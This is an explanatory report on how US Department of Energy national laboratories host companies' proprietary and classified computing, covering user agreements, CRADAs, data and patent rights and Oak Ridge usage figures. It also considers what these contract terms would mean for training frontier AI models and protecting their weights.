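# How US national laboratories have run proprietary and classified computing for industry, and what that record says about training frontier AI there

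## The laboratories, their computers and the question about AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Engineers from private companies use some of these machines to design engines and turbines. Other machines, on closed networks, simulate nuclear weapons. Since 2025 the laboratories have also run AI companies' models, and there are now proposals to train the most capable models at laboratory sites. The argument for this is that the laboratories have hosted companies and guarded secrets for decades. How far that record applies to AI depends a good deal on which secrets and which machines are involved.

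### Government-owned, contractor-run

DOE owns the laboratories and their computers but hires contractors to run all but one of the laboratories. A contractor may be a university, a non-profit or a company. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for instance, and the company UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this model to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and used contractors to recruit leading scientists. Congress kept the model in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Such laboratories are usually called GOCO, short for "government-owned, contractor-operated", as in the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020).

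The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists the contractors' low fees, which average under 3.5% of operating costs, as an advantage of this arrangement. Another is that the department can change the contractor without wholesale disruption of the laboratory.

A company signs its agreement with the contractor, but its files sit on a federal computer, which is awkward if the company has secrets. Under the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's undated *OLCF Policy Guide*, users have no expectation of privacy. UT-Battelle may monitor everything they do on the machines and pass what it learns to investigators without telling the users first.

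### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, and pays for most of the department's basic research. Congress gave it $8.24 billion in fiscal 2024, about $1 billion of it for computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The large computers at these laboratories are user facilities, so outsiders, including companies, can apply for time and compete on the merit of their proposals. The best known is Frontier at Oak Ridge, an exascale machine, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations a second.

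A recent project on Frontier illustrates this openness. A team at the University of Melbourne, working with the engine maker GE Aerospace, simulated how roughness on worn turbine blades affects heat and drag inside a jet engine. The runs used more than 2,500 of Frontier's nodes, the individual computers that make up the system. GE is using the findings in its next generation of turbines, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier provides high fidelity insights into turbine aerothermal performance* (2026). The team also published the findings in an engineering journal, where GE's competitors can read them.

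Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to another part of DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Nikitin (2024), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, describes it as a semi-autonomous agency, dating from 2000, that is responsible for maintaining the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The big computers at its laboratories exist mainly for that job. El Capitan, at Livermore, has a peak speed of 2.79 quintillion (billion billion) calculations a second. It does its weapons work on a classified network, which DOE has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the internet. Before it moved to classified operations, researchers used it for a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

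A laboratory's name is only a rough guide to what is allowed on each of its computers. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* explains that the department keeps separate systems for open science, for "controlled unclassified" information (sensitive but not legally classified) and for classified data. A weapons laboratory has unclassified machines too, and a company's experience on one of those would reveal little about working on the laboratory's classified machines.

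### Whose secret it is

The laboratories handle both proprietary information, which is a company's secret, and classified information, which is the government's. People who discuss the laboratories' experience with "sensitive" work often conflate the two, although different laws cover them and a leak has different consequences for each.

In 2014, for example, tests of a GE gas turbine revealed an unexpected combustion instability. GE judged it harmless in that turbine but did not know whether it would recur in a new design, the 7HA.02. One worry was that a new method of injecting fuel at a second, later point in the combustor might make the instability stronger. GE had neither a model that could predict this nor a computer large enough to run one. In 2015, its researchers and a software firm, Cascade Technologies, took the problem to Titan, then Oak Ridge's largest computer. They reproduced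 the instability and predicted that it would not affect the new turbine, and physical tests later confirmed the prediction. The first units went into two Texas power plants in 2017, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Advanced simulation on Titan contributes to breakthrough efficiency gains*.

GE owns the detailed design of that combustor. Trade secret law and any terms in GE's contracts protect it, but trade secret protection lasts only while GE takes reasonable care to keep the design secret. If it leaks, GE can go to court but loses some of its lead over competitors. The computer centre accepts very little of that risk. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2020) told companies in a presentation that it had procedures to protect proprietary information and comply with export controls. But under its policy guide, the centre does not guarantee that other people cannot get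 at a user's data. Staff and authorised vendor personnel with administrator rights can see every file on the system. The guide's firmest protection is a requirement that all data from a sensitive project be removed from the machines within 30 days of the project's end.

GE's design was secret, but its 2015 runs at Oak Ridge were almost certainly not proprietary in the strict sense. Companies there can compute for free if they release meaningful results, or pay the full cost and keep the results to themselves. Only the paid option is strictly proprietary, and it has been rare. The trade publication AIwire (2016) reported that no company had used it on Titan in the seven years of Oak Ridge's industry programme. Later GE work also combined private material with openly awarded computing time. *Exascale drives industry innovation for a better future* (Meissner, 2023) describes GE researchers running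 the company's own custom code on Frontier to study a new engine, with time they had won through peer review.

Nuclear warhead design is an example of the government's secret work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is designing the W87-1 to replace an ageing warhead on land-based missiles, and expects it to be the first modern warhead made entirely of newly manufactured parts (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Its physicists use the El Capitan supercomputer to model weapon performance in three dimensions and estimate the uncertainty of each result. Those simulations, together with laboratory experiments, inform the decision to certify that a weapon will work. Livermore also hosts the main data centre for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment that lets the weapons laboratories and factories work on designs together.

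Nearly everything of substance in such a simulation is Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the class. The definition depends on the subject, regardless of who wrote the document or paid for the computer time. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes such information on with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe it would have that effect faces up to ten years.

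GE is free to publish its combustor design, but Livermore's contractor cannot choose to publish a warhead design. A trade secret stops being one once it is generally known, while a leaked warhead design remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. The rules also keep the two kinds of work physically apart, since Oak Ridge's guide bans classified information from its machines. Oak Ridge's years of hosting engine makers are therefore evidence about handling commercial secrets on shared, unclassified computers, but not about keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

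### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. A frontier training run, one at or near the limit of current capability, uses tens of thousands of chips or more. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for training.

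Stealing a trained model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly took 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts, according to the Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single machine of up to 5 gigawatts for as early as 2028. A thief avoids paying for training and needs only enough chips for inference. Stolen turbine drawings are less immediately useful, because the thief still has to build the turbine.

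Developers worry about losing models they spent heavily to build, and governments worry about who else would have them. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz calls unreleased weights and training data high-value targets for states that lag behind in computing. Wentz cites FBI warnings that China and others are targeting US AI firms, and breaches that OpenAI has reported in its own systems. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, argues that AI firms all spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and one that spent enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind.

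Model weights are a company's property, and legally they look much more like GE's combustor than Livermore's warhead, but the attackers people fear are the ones that classified networks exist to keep out. A model trained on weapons data would be legally different, because the definition of Restricted Data is broad enough to cover it.

### What "at a laboratory site" can mean

Laboratory staff were early to propose large AI projects at the laboratories. In 2023 they took a 200-page report to Congress in support of a multibillion-dollar programme of AI for science, energy and security, which would have produced the laboratories' own models (Taylor, 2023, *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). More recent proposals concern the AI companies' models, or a national effort that would use them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists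 about how to set up and secure such an effort. The Institute for Progress wants the government to offer faster permits and help with power, including on federal land, in return for serious security. Wentz sees gains in training and testing frontier models on computers designed for national security work.

Wentz also raises the objection that putting AI companies next to weapons laboratories puts two targets in one place. A spy who only wanted a company's model weights might also learn something about nuclear work, and the US government might mistake a commercial theft for reconnaissance of its nuclear systems and respond accordingly.

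The laboratories guard secrets and host companies, but mostly on different machines, so it matters what a proposal means by training "at" a laboratory. It could mean three things, and each has an existing example.

A company can use a laboratory's computer, as GE does. The government owns the machine, which is unclassified and shared with other users, and the secrets that need protecting are the company's. GE Aerospace (2025) says it has won more than 3 million hours on DOE supercomputers since 2022, all through peer-reviewed competition. Under this arrangement, an AI developer would produce the weights of its frontier model on a machine like Frontier.

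In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers from all three National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories share it, according to the agency's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The machine holds both the company's secret model and the government's secret questions to it. However, Venado runs these models for inference, and OpenAI had trained them before they got to Los Alamos.

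A company can also build its own data centre on DOE land. In July 2026 DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, part of a privately funded project of more than $100 billion that should be complete in 2031. The campus's power capacity is on the scale that AI developers talk about. The government's role is closer to a landlord's. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) covers electricity, jobs and land, but not how anyone would guard a model there.

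Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant, not a laboratory. It shut in 2013, and DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065. *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that DOE has a similar project at another old enrichment plant, Portsmouth in Ohio, and has picked a contractor to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Savannah River has a national laboratory, but the site is best known for making plutonium and tritium for weapons. At Oak Ridge, a private campus would have been near Frontier. DOE had asked for proposals there but was not accepting them by August 2026, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

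## The contracts under which companies use laboratory computers

Before a company can use a laboratory's computers, it signs a contract with the contractor that runs the laboratory. The contract settles who pays, who owns the results and how much of them the public can see. Apart from newer deals in which companies help pay for the machines, these contracts take a few standard forms. Under a user agreement, a company runs its own work on the laboratory's equipment. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the company and the laboratory do research together. A company can also pay the laboratory to do the work, through a Strategic Partnership Project or an Agreement for Commercializing Technology.

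User agreements are evidence of how companies use unclassified machines, either for proprietary work or for work they mean to publish. The other contracts can involve classified technology, but only if a DOE contracting officer approves the arrangement first.

### What counts as a user facility

The rules on price and publication follow from the Office of Science's definition of a user facility, set out in a memorandum of January 2012. *Department of Energy User Facilities* (2012), a hearing record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, quotes the definition in full. A user facility must be open to all potential users, whatever their nationality or institution. It must allocate its time by merit review, give users the resources to work safely and efficiently, and support a formal organisation that represents them. Users pay no fees if they intend to publish in the open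 literature, but they pay the full cost of proprietary work. The facility must also not compete with capability available from the private sector.

In December 2025 the DOE Office of Science still had the definition on its website, with the conditions on nationality, merit review and price in the same words. The *Office of Science Designation of a User Facility Memo* requires a laboratory that wants user facility status for one of its facilities to show that the facility fits the definition and to name the contracts that will govern access.

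The definition had to cover much more than supercomputers. Three of the 31 user facilities that the Office of Science supported in 2012 were supercomputer centres. Many of the others were x-ray sources, neutron sources and particle accelerators, where a visiting company might bring a sample, measure it and take the data home.

Frontier AI training does not fit the definition well. A centre open to users of any nationality may have foreign users on the same machine as a model's weights. Cloud companies rent out AI chips, so a laboratory that sold the same service might well be competing with them. The laboratory could argue that it offers better security, but it promises very little security in its user agreements.

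### Why DOE gives up its patent rights

By default, the government owns what a company invents at a DOE laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974 give DOE title to inventions that arise under almost any agreement with it, even if DOE spends nothing. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small businesses and non-profits keep what they invent with federal funding, but it does not apply to user agreements, because they are not funding agreements.

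DOE avoids this problem with class waivers, which give up the government's claim to inventions for a whole group of users in advance, so that each company does not have to negotiate its own waiver. When DOE gives up ownership, it can still keep a free licence to use the invention for government purposes. It can also keep march-in rights, which let it force the owner to license other companies, for instance if the owner is not putting the invention to use. Finally, it can require a preference for US industry, which ties exclusive US licences to manufacture in the United States.

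DOE keeps no patent rights in the inventions of companies that pay the full cost of using its laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, which replaced a narrower waiver of 1991, explains why. The department's lawyers found no law that required the government to keep these rights, so they treated the matter as a policy choice. They reasoned that a paying user draws on the laboratory's equipment but not on its expertise. They added that, in their experience, paying users do not invent anything new at the laboratory, but go there to measure a material or confirm research they have already done elsewhere.

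This last argument applies much better to an x-ray source than to a training run. An AI developer would bring text and code and leave with a new model. Because the terms are a policy choice, DOE could probably ask such a developer for more without a new law.

The waiver treats data separately from inventions. Other laws normally stop DOE from withholding technical data produced in its laboratories, but the waiver lets paying users mark their data as proprietary. This matters more to an AI developer than the patent terms do, because model weights are data rather than an invention.

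### The non-proprietary user agreement

Users of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), the supercomputer centre at Berkeley, sign its *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) if they plan to publish. The agreement follows a DOE-wide model and is between the user's institution and the operating contractor, the University of California. DOE does not sign, but its contracting officer must approve any change to the clauses on patents, data, liability and cyber security. The agreement warns that such changes will probably delay access, and suggests a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or similar contract for anyone who needs more flexible terms.

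Each side bears its own costs, and the agreement renews automatically every five years. The user's staff do the work, with or without help from laboratory scientists. The user can keep title to its own inventions, and the two sides share title to any they make jointly. The contractor's contract with DOE covers the contractor's inventions. The government gets a free, permanent licence to the user's inventions, and march-in rights and the preference for US industry also apply to them.

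The user keeps much less control over data. The government has "Unlimited Rights" in technical data that the user first produces or "specifically" uses in the work. It can use, copy or disclose them "in any manner and for any purpose whatsoever", and let others do the same. The user may exploit the new data privately but may not mark them as proprietary. The rule on data "specifically used" also covers material that the user brings with it. The user brings in trade secrets "at USER's own risk", and its own labels on them make no difference. Commercial software from a third party is exempt, as long as the user has not modified it.

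The project's title and scope are public from the start, and the user must submit a non-proprietary report at the end. The user also sends the laboratory a copy of any article 14 days before publishing it. The agreement does not oblige the user to publish every file, but it lets the government release whatever it holds. The Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* describes the outcome a little more strictly, as research data becoming public.

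### The proprietary user agreement

A company that wants to keep its results instead signs NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) with the same contractor. Under DOE's full cost recovery rule, it pays the whole cost of the resources it uses, including staff time. It cannot pay with federal money, and most of these users pay at least part of the cost before work begins. NERSC sets its rates at the start of each fiscal year and can revise them during the year. Where it applies, the company also pays a federal administrative charge, which the law caps at 3% of the full cost.

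Only the company does the research. Laboratory staff may operate equipment for a paying user if training the user would take too long or be unsafe, but they may not collaborate on the research. The Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre at Berkeley, was still offering a similar agreement in July 2026. Its staff can give technical assistance but do not generate or review the company's data.

The company can take full title to its inventions, with no government licence or march-in rights, but it must report each invention within six months. It also keeps its data, provided it marks them properly. A document needs a legend on the cover and a mark on every page that contains a secret. The contractor and the government may not disclose marked data to outsiders, but they can share them within the government and dispute the marking.

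Even so, some information about the project must be public. To get approval, the company submits a nonproprietary description of the work, and the agreement says "the scope of work and title shall not be considered proprietary information". The company must also provide a public-facing report at the end and, for each project, agree with the contractor on "a meaningful list of research results and data" for release. The model contract attached to DOE's class waiver requires the final report but no such list. A company that pays full price at NERSC therefore gets less secrecy than DOE policy would allow.

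Two further clauses would concern a company with valuable data on the machine. DOE and the contractor have an unrestricted right to inspect all the user's code, files and data to check compliance with the rules. The government also gets unlimited rights in any technical data, including proprietary data, that the company has not removed by the end of the agreement. Equipment can stay for another 60 days, but there is no grace period for data. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and NERSC can end it immediately if it decides that a user has broken its policies.

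The agreement offers no protection against theft. The user is "solely responsible for the security and protection of Electronic Information", so it has to judge whether the centre's passwords, file permissions and network security are good enough, and should store only what it considers safe there. If secrets leaked, the company would find it hard to recover lost profits, because the agreement rules out liability for consequential damages. Like Oak Ridge, NERSC bans classified information from its machines.

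### Free computing for private work

Full cost recovery is expensive, and small companies in particular struggle to pay it. The Department of Energy (DOE) has therefore created a mixed arrangement in which it provides the computing time and the company keeps most of the results. DOE's *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users* sets the terms for one programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which awards time at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. ASCR is the computing office within DOE's Office of Science.

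The company signs with the contractor that runs the centre. It pays nothing for the machine but must fund its side of the project without federal money. Its own staff do the research, although the centre's staff can give substantial help with preparing and running the code. The company owns its inventions and data, and the government keeps no licence, march-in rights or preference for US industry. In return, the company and the contractor must agree on a meaningful list of results to release, and the company does not have to publish anything else.

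This bargain lets a company compute at Oak Ridge for free and still keep a turbine design to itself. DOE reached it in stages. A 2007 waiver offered it to all companies that won time through INCITE, DOE's largest competition for supercomputer time. In 2009 DOE let Oak Ridge run a pilot of up to three projects, using time that the lab's director hands out, and in 2011 it removed the limit. The ALCC waiver followed, covering awards from fiscal 2015 onwards.

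The waiver is meant for companies controlled by US citizens or entities. A foreign-controlled company can also qualify if DOE decides that this would serve the programme and the national interest.

Companies have to win the time in a peer-reviewed competition, which would be a serious obstacle for a frontier AI developer. ALCC can allocate up to 30% of the three centres' resources, and it favours risky simulations that bear directly on DOE's mission. In 2014 it made 43 awards totalling more than 3 billion processor hours. The largest project got 350 million hours, less than 12% of the total. ALCC spreads its time across climate models, new materials and bioenergy, and it would have to change a good deal to give one company most of a machine for months.

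### Cooperative research agreements

In a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the laboratory's own scientists take part in the work. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets the rules for these agreements in *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), an order of 5 August that replaced rules from 2024. The contractor that operates the laboratory signs the agreement with one or more non-federal partners. A DOE contracting officer must approve the project unless it fits a scope of work that DOE has already approved. Both sides contribute staff, equipment, services or intellectual property. The company may also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not give money to the company.

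If laboratory staff make an invention in the project, the company can by law choose an exclusive licence to it, in a field of use agreed beforehand and for reasonable compensation. The government gets the right to use any intellectual property that comes out of the project. Contractors must also include a provision on US competitiveness and give preference to US-owned businesses.

Fermilab's *DEAR 970.5227-3 Technology Transfer Mission* (2024), a standard clause in the contract for the physics laboratory near Chicago, lets DOE withhold some data from requests under the Freedom of Information Act for up to five years after a project first produces them. This applies to data that would have counted as a trade secret if an outside company had supplied them. Under the 2026 order, the contractor and the company can ask for up to 30 years. They have to explain in writing why the technology could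 need that long to reach the market, and DOE has to agree.

The protection keeps data from the public but not from the rest of DOE. If the contracting officer asks, the laboratory must send protected data to other DOE sites for government use, with a label that states the restrictions. A company can avoid this only if the officer has agreed to an exception in advance.

Every CRADA also ends with a technical report to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which withholds any protected report until the protection period ends. This fits a general policy, restated in DOE's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), that the public should have timely access to the results of research DOE funds or supports.

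### Paying the laboratory to do the work

DOE used to call Strategic Partnership Projects "Work for Others". The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), also from 5 August, sets the current rules for companies and other non-federal sponsors. The sponsor signs an agreement with the contractor and reimburses the full cost. Laboratory staff usually do the work, but Strategic Partnership Projects also include an outsider's use of the facilities.

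Under the clause in the Fermilab contract, class waivers determine who owns inventions and data, which the order leaves open. The waivers normally give the patent rights to the sponsor, and sponsors can usually mark the data as proprietary as well. The order has no equivalent of the final report that a CRADA requires. Any rights the government keeps depend on the waiver and the individual contract.

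This arrangement could appeal to an AI developer with money and secrets to protect, but a project must not put the laboratory in direct competition with the US private sector. One stated purpose of these projects is to open up specialised facilities "when private-sector facilities are inadequate". A developer that could rent similar chips from a cloud company would struggle to show that private facilities are inadequate, unless it could point to something that only a laboratory has. The sponsor must normally also cover the government and the contractor against general and product liability claims.

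An Agreement for Commercializing Technology, or ACT, is also sponsored research for which the sponsor pays in full. It differs in that the contractor takes on the work at its own risk, so it is in principle freer to accept terms that the government would not, such as a guarantee of performance. A contractor can offer ACTs only if its contract with DOE includes the relevant clause. The standard waiver again gives patent rights to the sponsor, unless the contracting officer grants an exception. The waiver and the negotiated terms determine data rights, publication and the government's remaining rights. DOE still recognises ACTs, which its *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) lists among the agreements to which it does not apply.

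When a company plans to pay all or nearly all of the cost of a CRADA, the contractor must tell it that user agreements, Strategic Partnership Projects and ACTs are also available.

### Who would own a model's weights

The table gives the likely result under each contract if an AI developer trains a large language model from scratch on a laboratory computer, using its own text and code, and labels its files as the contract requires.

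| Contract | Who would own the weights | What the government could do with them | What would become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proprietary user agreement | The developer could use them, but not exclusively | Use, copy, publish or pass on any copy it holds | Title, scope and final report; the weights too, if the government chose |
| Proprietary user agreement | The developer | Inspect them; use or publish any copy left behind | Title, scope and final report; at NERSC, also an agreed list of results |
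| ALCC agreement | The developer | No licence under the waiver | An agreed list of results |
| CRADA | Depends on who did the work and what the parties negotiated | Use them, and copy them to other DOE sites | A final report; the weights could lose protection after five years |
| Strategic Partnership Project | Probably the developer, as sponsor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
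| ACT | Probably the developer, as sponsor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

These answers are inferences, because none of the standard terms mentions weights. For the user agreements, they rest on the definition of technical data. At NERSC, that means recorded scientific or technical information in any form, which almost certainly includes weights.

No commercial developer would sign the non-proprietary agreement for a model it meant to sell, because the government could publish the weights, training text and code or give them to a competitor. The government would first need a copy, though, and the developer has to hand over only the data that its proposal lists or that staff need for their work and safety. The exemption for third-party software covers only unmodified software, so a developer that started from someone else's freely available model would probably lose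 any exemption as soon as it trained the model further.

The proprietary agreement is much safer, but it may not protect a trained model. A note in the Department of Energy's model contract lets a laboratory refuse protection for data that a user first produces at the facility, unless the data embody secrets the user already had. A trained model's weights are new, so a laboratory could argue that they aren't protected. The developer would answer that the weights embody its private text and training methods. NERSC has not put this restriction in its own template, but another laboratory could.

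The rule about leftover data is also far more dangerous for a model than for an engine simulation. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not waste the whole run, and the late checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. If the developer overlooked one when the agreement ended, the government would have unlimited rights in it. NERSC may also keep its own backups until it deletes or overwrites them. The government does not get unlimited rights in those, but NERSC would still hold copies of the model. The developer can ask NERSC not to make backups.

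Under the ALCC agreement, the argument would be over what counts as a meaningful list of results. An engine maker can release some findings about heat and airflow without revealing the shape of the part. What an AI developer should release is less obvious, and the waiver gives no guidance. The developer could share test scores with little harm to itself, but the contractor might reasonably want the model's design or the training method, which many developers keep secret.

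A CRADA's five years of protection might be enough commercially, because AI models go out of date quickly. It is less adequate for security, because a model that could help with cyberattacks or weapons may still be dangerous after it has stopped making money. After the five years, DOE could no longer rely on this particular protection to refuse a request for the weights, though it would not have to publish them. Ownership would also get complicated if laboratory scientists had helped design the training.

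NERSC also bars users from working on the design or development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI developers routinely test whether their models could help somebody build such weapons, and it is unclear whether those tests would break the rule. Users need written permission for anything that might change the centre's legal or security status, and the contractor can refuse it at its discretion. Hosting model weights that a foreign government wanted to steal could easily require that permission. If a product built on a developer's model injured someone, the developer would have to indemnify the government and the contractor against the claim.

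DOE has since written contract templates that do name weights. In July 2026 it posted *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) for the Genesis Mission, its national programme to speed up science with AI. The templates define weights as internal variables that training optimises so that a model can make predictions or decisions. Under them, a party owns a model it develops alone, and parties that develop one together own it jointly.

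The laboratory and the company can choose who owns the new weights of a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model with some additional training. They can assign ownership to whoever did the training, subject to the original model's licence, or share it. They can also divide ownership so that the laboratory owns the architecture and training code while the company owns the weights for the particular task.

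Under these templates, owning a model gives a company limited control over its use and distribution. The parties can mark a model as protected for five years, but the licences to deploy it override the marking. In the version more favourable to the company, the company may deploy the model in the United States, but DOE and the laboratory keep a permanent right to use, modify and distribute it. They agree to wait two years after the project before distributing non-public material outside the government, except to support contractors who sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the other version, DOE and the contractor deploy the model, and the company may distribute it only to its own support contractors.

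A company that sells access to a frontier model could hardly accept either version. The templates are meant for unclassified research fit for public release, with models that the wider scientific community can use through a DOE cloud service. They are still stricter about foreign access than the older user agreements. A company needs DOE's approval to give non-public project data to businesses controlled by countries such as China or Russia, whereas a user facility is supposed to be open to users of any nationality.

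## What industry has actually run at the laboratories

Most companies at Oak Ridge have taken free computing time and published at least some of what they found, although a company can pay a DOE supercomputer centre to keep its results private. Oak Ridge's industry programme, ACCEL (Accelerating Competitiveness through Computational Excellence), provides the best figures on what companies do at the laboratories. Its machines are unclassified, so the programme is evidence about protecting commercial secrets, not government secrets.

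### How a company gets time at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's ACCEL program began in 2008. In its first 12 years it hosted 226 projects from 65 companies, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The companies ranged from General Motors and Procter & Gamble to small firms such as KatRisk and Microsurgeonbot. Oak Ridge reserves no part of its machines for industry, so companies compete with universities and government laboratories for time. ACCEL's staff guide the companies through that process.

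A company with a small project can apply to the computing centre's director at any time of year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory offers up to 20,000 node-hours this way, equivalent to about two hours on all of the roughly 9,400 nodes in its Frontier supercomputer. A company that needs more has to wait for one of the annual competitions, ALCC or INCITE. INCITE usually requires applicants to show that they can use at least 20% of a machine at once.

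In 2012, INCITE received 60% of the time on Jaguar, then Oak Ridge's main computer, ALCC received 30%, and the director could allocate the other 10%. Suzy Tichenor, who has run ACCEL from the start, gave these figures to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for its hearing on user facilities that year.

EnterpriseTech's *Giving Businesses Access to the World's No. 2 Supercomputer* reported that review takes from 30 days for smaller projects to five months for larger ones. The company and the laboratory must then settle the user agreement, the publication rules and any concerns about intellectual property and cyber security before anyone can log in. Tichenor has compared this to assembling a jigsaw puzzle, because the laboratory's rules do not always match corporate practice.

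ACCEL projects usually last six to 12 months and should tackle a problem that the company cannot solve on its own computers. In *Accelerating Competitiveness through Computational ExceLlence*, a 2020 presentation to companies, Tichenor called ACCEL an "innovation" shop and not a "cycles" shop. It is not meant for companies that have only run out of processors before a deadline. An AI developer that only wanted to rent a lot of chips would be a poor fit, though one that also wanted to work with the laboratory's scientists might do better.

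### How much of the machines companies use

In 2014, 34 industrial projects used 263 million hours on Titan, or 6% of the total. The number of hours looks large because Oak Ridge counted many hours for each hour a node ran. The number of industrial projects rose to 43 the following year.

If industry's 263 million hours were 6% of the total, the total was about 4.4 billion. Titan's 18,688 nodes could supply at most 164 million node-hours in a year, so even allowing for rounding, each node-hour must have counted as about 25 hours or more. A factor of 30 would fit well, since it would mean that Titan was busy about 89% of the time. On that assumption, industry used the equivalent of about 1,000 nodes running all year.

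A decade later the share had more than doubled. In *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment*, Abraham, Abston and colleagues (2025) counted 38 industrial projects for 2024, which used about 14% of the combined hours on Frontier and an older machine, Summit. Oak Ridge now reports usage in node-hours, so the conversion is simpler. The last column of the table counts graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are also used to train AI models.

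| Machine and year | Industrial projects | Share of hours used | Equivalent in nodes running all year | GPUs in those nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, 2014 | 34 | 6% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Summit, 2024 | 10 | 18% | about 440 | about 2,600 |
| Frontier, 2024 | 27 | 13% | about 950 | about 3,800 |

The remaining project in 2024 had time on Crusher, a smaller system.

Industry's use of Summit and Frontier in 2024 was therefore equivalent to about 6,400 GPUs running all year. Training GPT-4 alone reportedly took 25,000 chips, about four times as many as all the companies at Oak Ridge used together, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed. The average industrial project on Frontier used the equivalent of 35 nodes, or about 140 GPUs, for a year.

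Companies use many of Frontier's nodes for short periods, a pattern that averages obscure. The turbine simulations for GE Aerospace ran on more than 2,500 nodes at once. Industrial projects were about 7% of Frontier's projects but used 13% of its hours, so they were also larger than average. Oak Ridge has experience running big jobs for companies, but ACCEL's figures include nothing close to a single company occupying most of a machine for months.

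### What companies have used the time for

Most of the work is engineering simulation, and much of it concerns how air, fuel or fire behaves. FM Global, a commercial property insurer, used Titan to study warehouse fires. New warehouses can be 60 to 100 feet tall, too big for the company to reproduce in its fire-testing laboratory, and its own 2,000-core computer could not simulate them in enough detail.

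Computer scientists at Oak Ridge helped FM Global adapt its FireFOAM software to run on thousands of processors instead of 100. The company then ran 40 to 50 simulations, each lasting two or three days, and was able to model goods stacked seven tiers high. The work helped it develop a new design for sprinklers inside the storage racks, which it shared with its clients and the public. FM Global insures its clients' warehouses and profits when they don't burn, so it had little reason to keep the design secret.

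Smaller companies have made large gains too. Ramgen Power Systems, a Seattle firm developing compressors for carbon storage, could use only a few hundred processors when it started on Jaguar. Two years later it was using more than 120,000, and work that had taken months took eight hours. SmartTruck Systems in South Carolina used Jaguar to design add-on parts that improve airflow around long-haul trucks, and halved the time from first concept to a design ready for manufacture.

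Some companies use Oak Ridge's computers to decide what to buy. GE used the Jaguar supercomputer to simulate unsteady airflow through rows of turbine blades, which it had never been able to do before. The results helped GE justify a major upgrade of its own computers, and the software it had adapted for Jaguar then ran on the new system. Such a trial is useful to an engine maker, but leading AI developers do not need one because they already know how to run software on very large machines and that more computing is useful.

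Even large engineering firms have struggled to keep up with hardware changes. Pratt & Whitney, Boeing and FM (formerly FM Global) all stopped using Oak Ridge's largest machines for a time because they were cautious about moving their software to GPUs. In 2024 Boeing won its first INCITE award since 2012.

A few companies have brought AI work to the laboratories. One new project in 2024 was from Atomic Canyon, a startup that used Frontier to develop an AI model for searching millions of documents in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database. The company wanted to speed up the paperwork for nuclear power plants.

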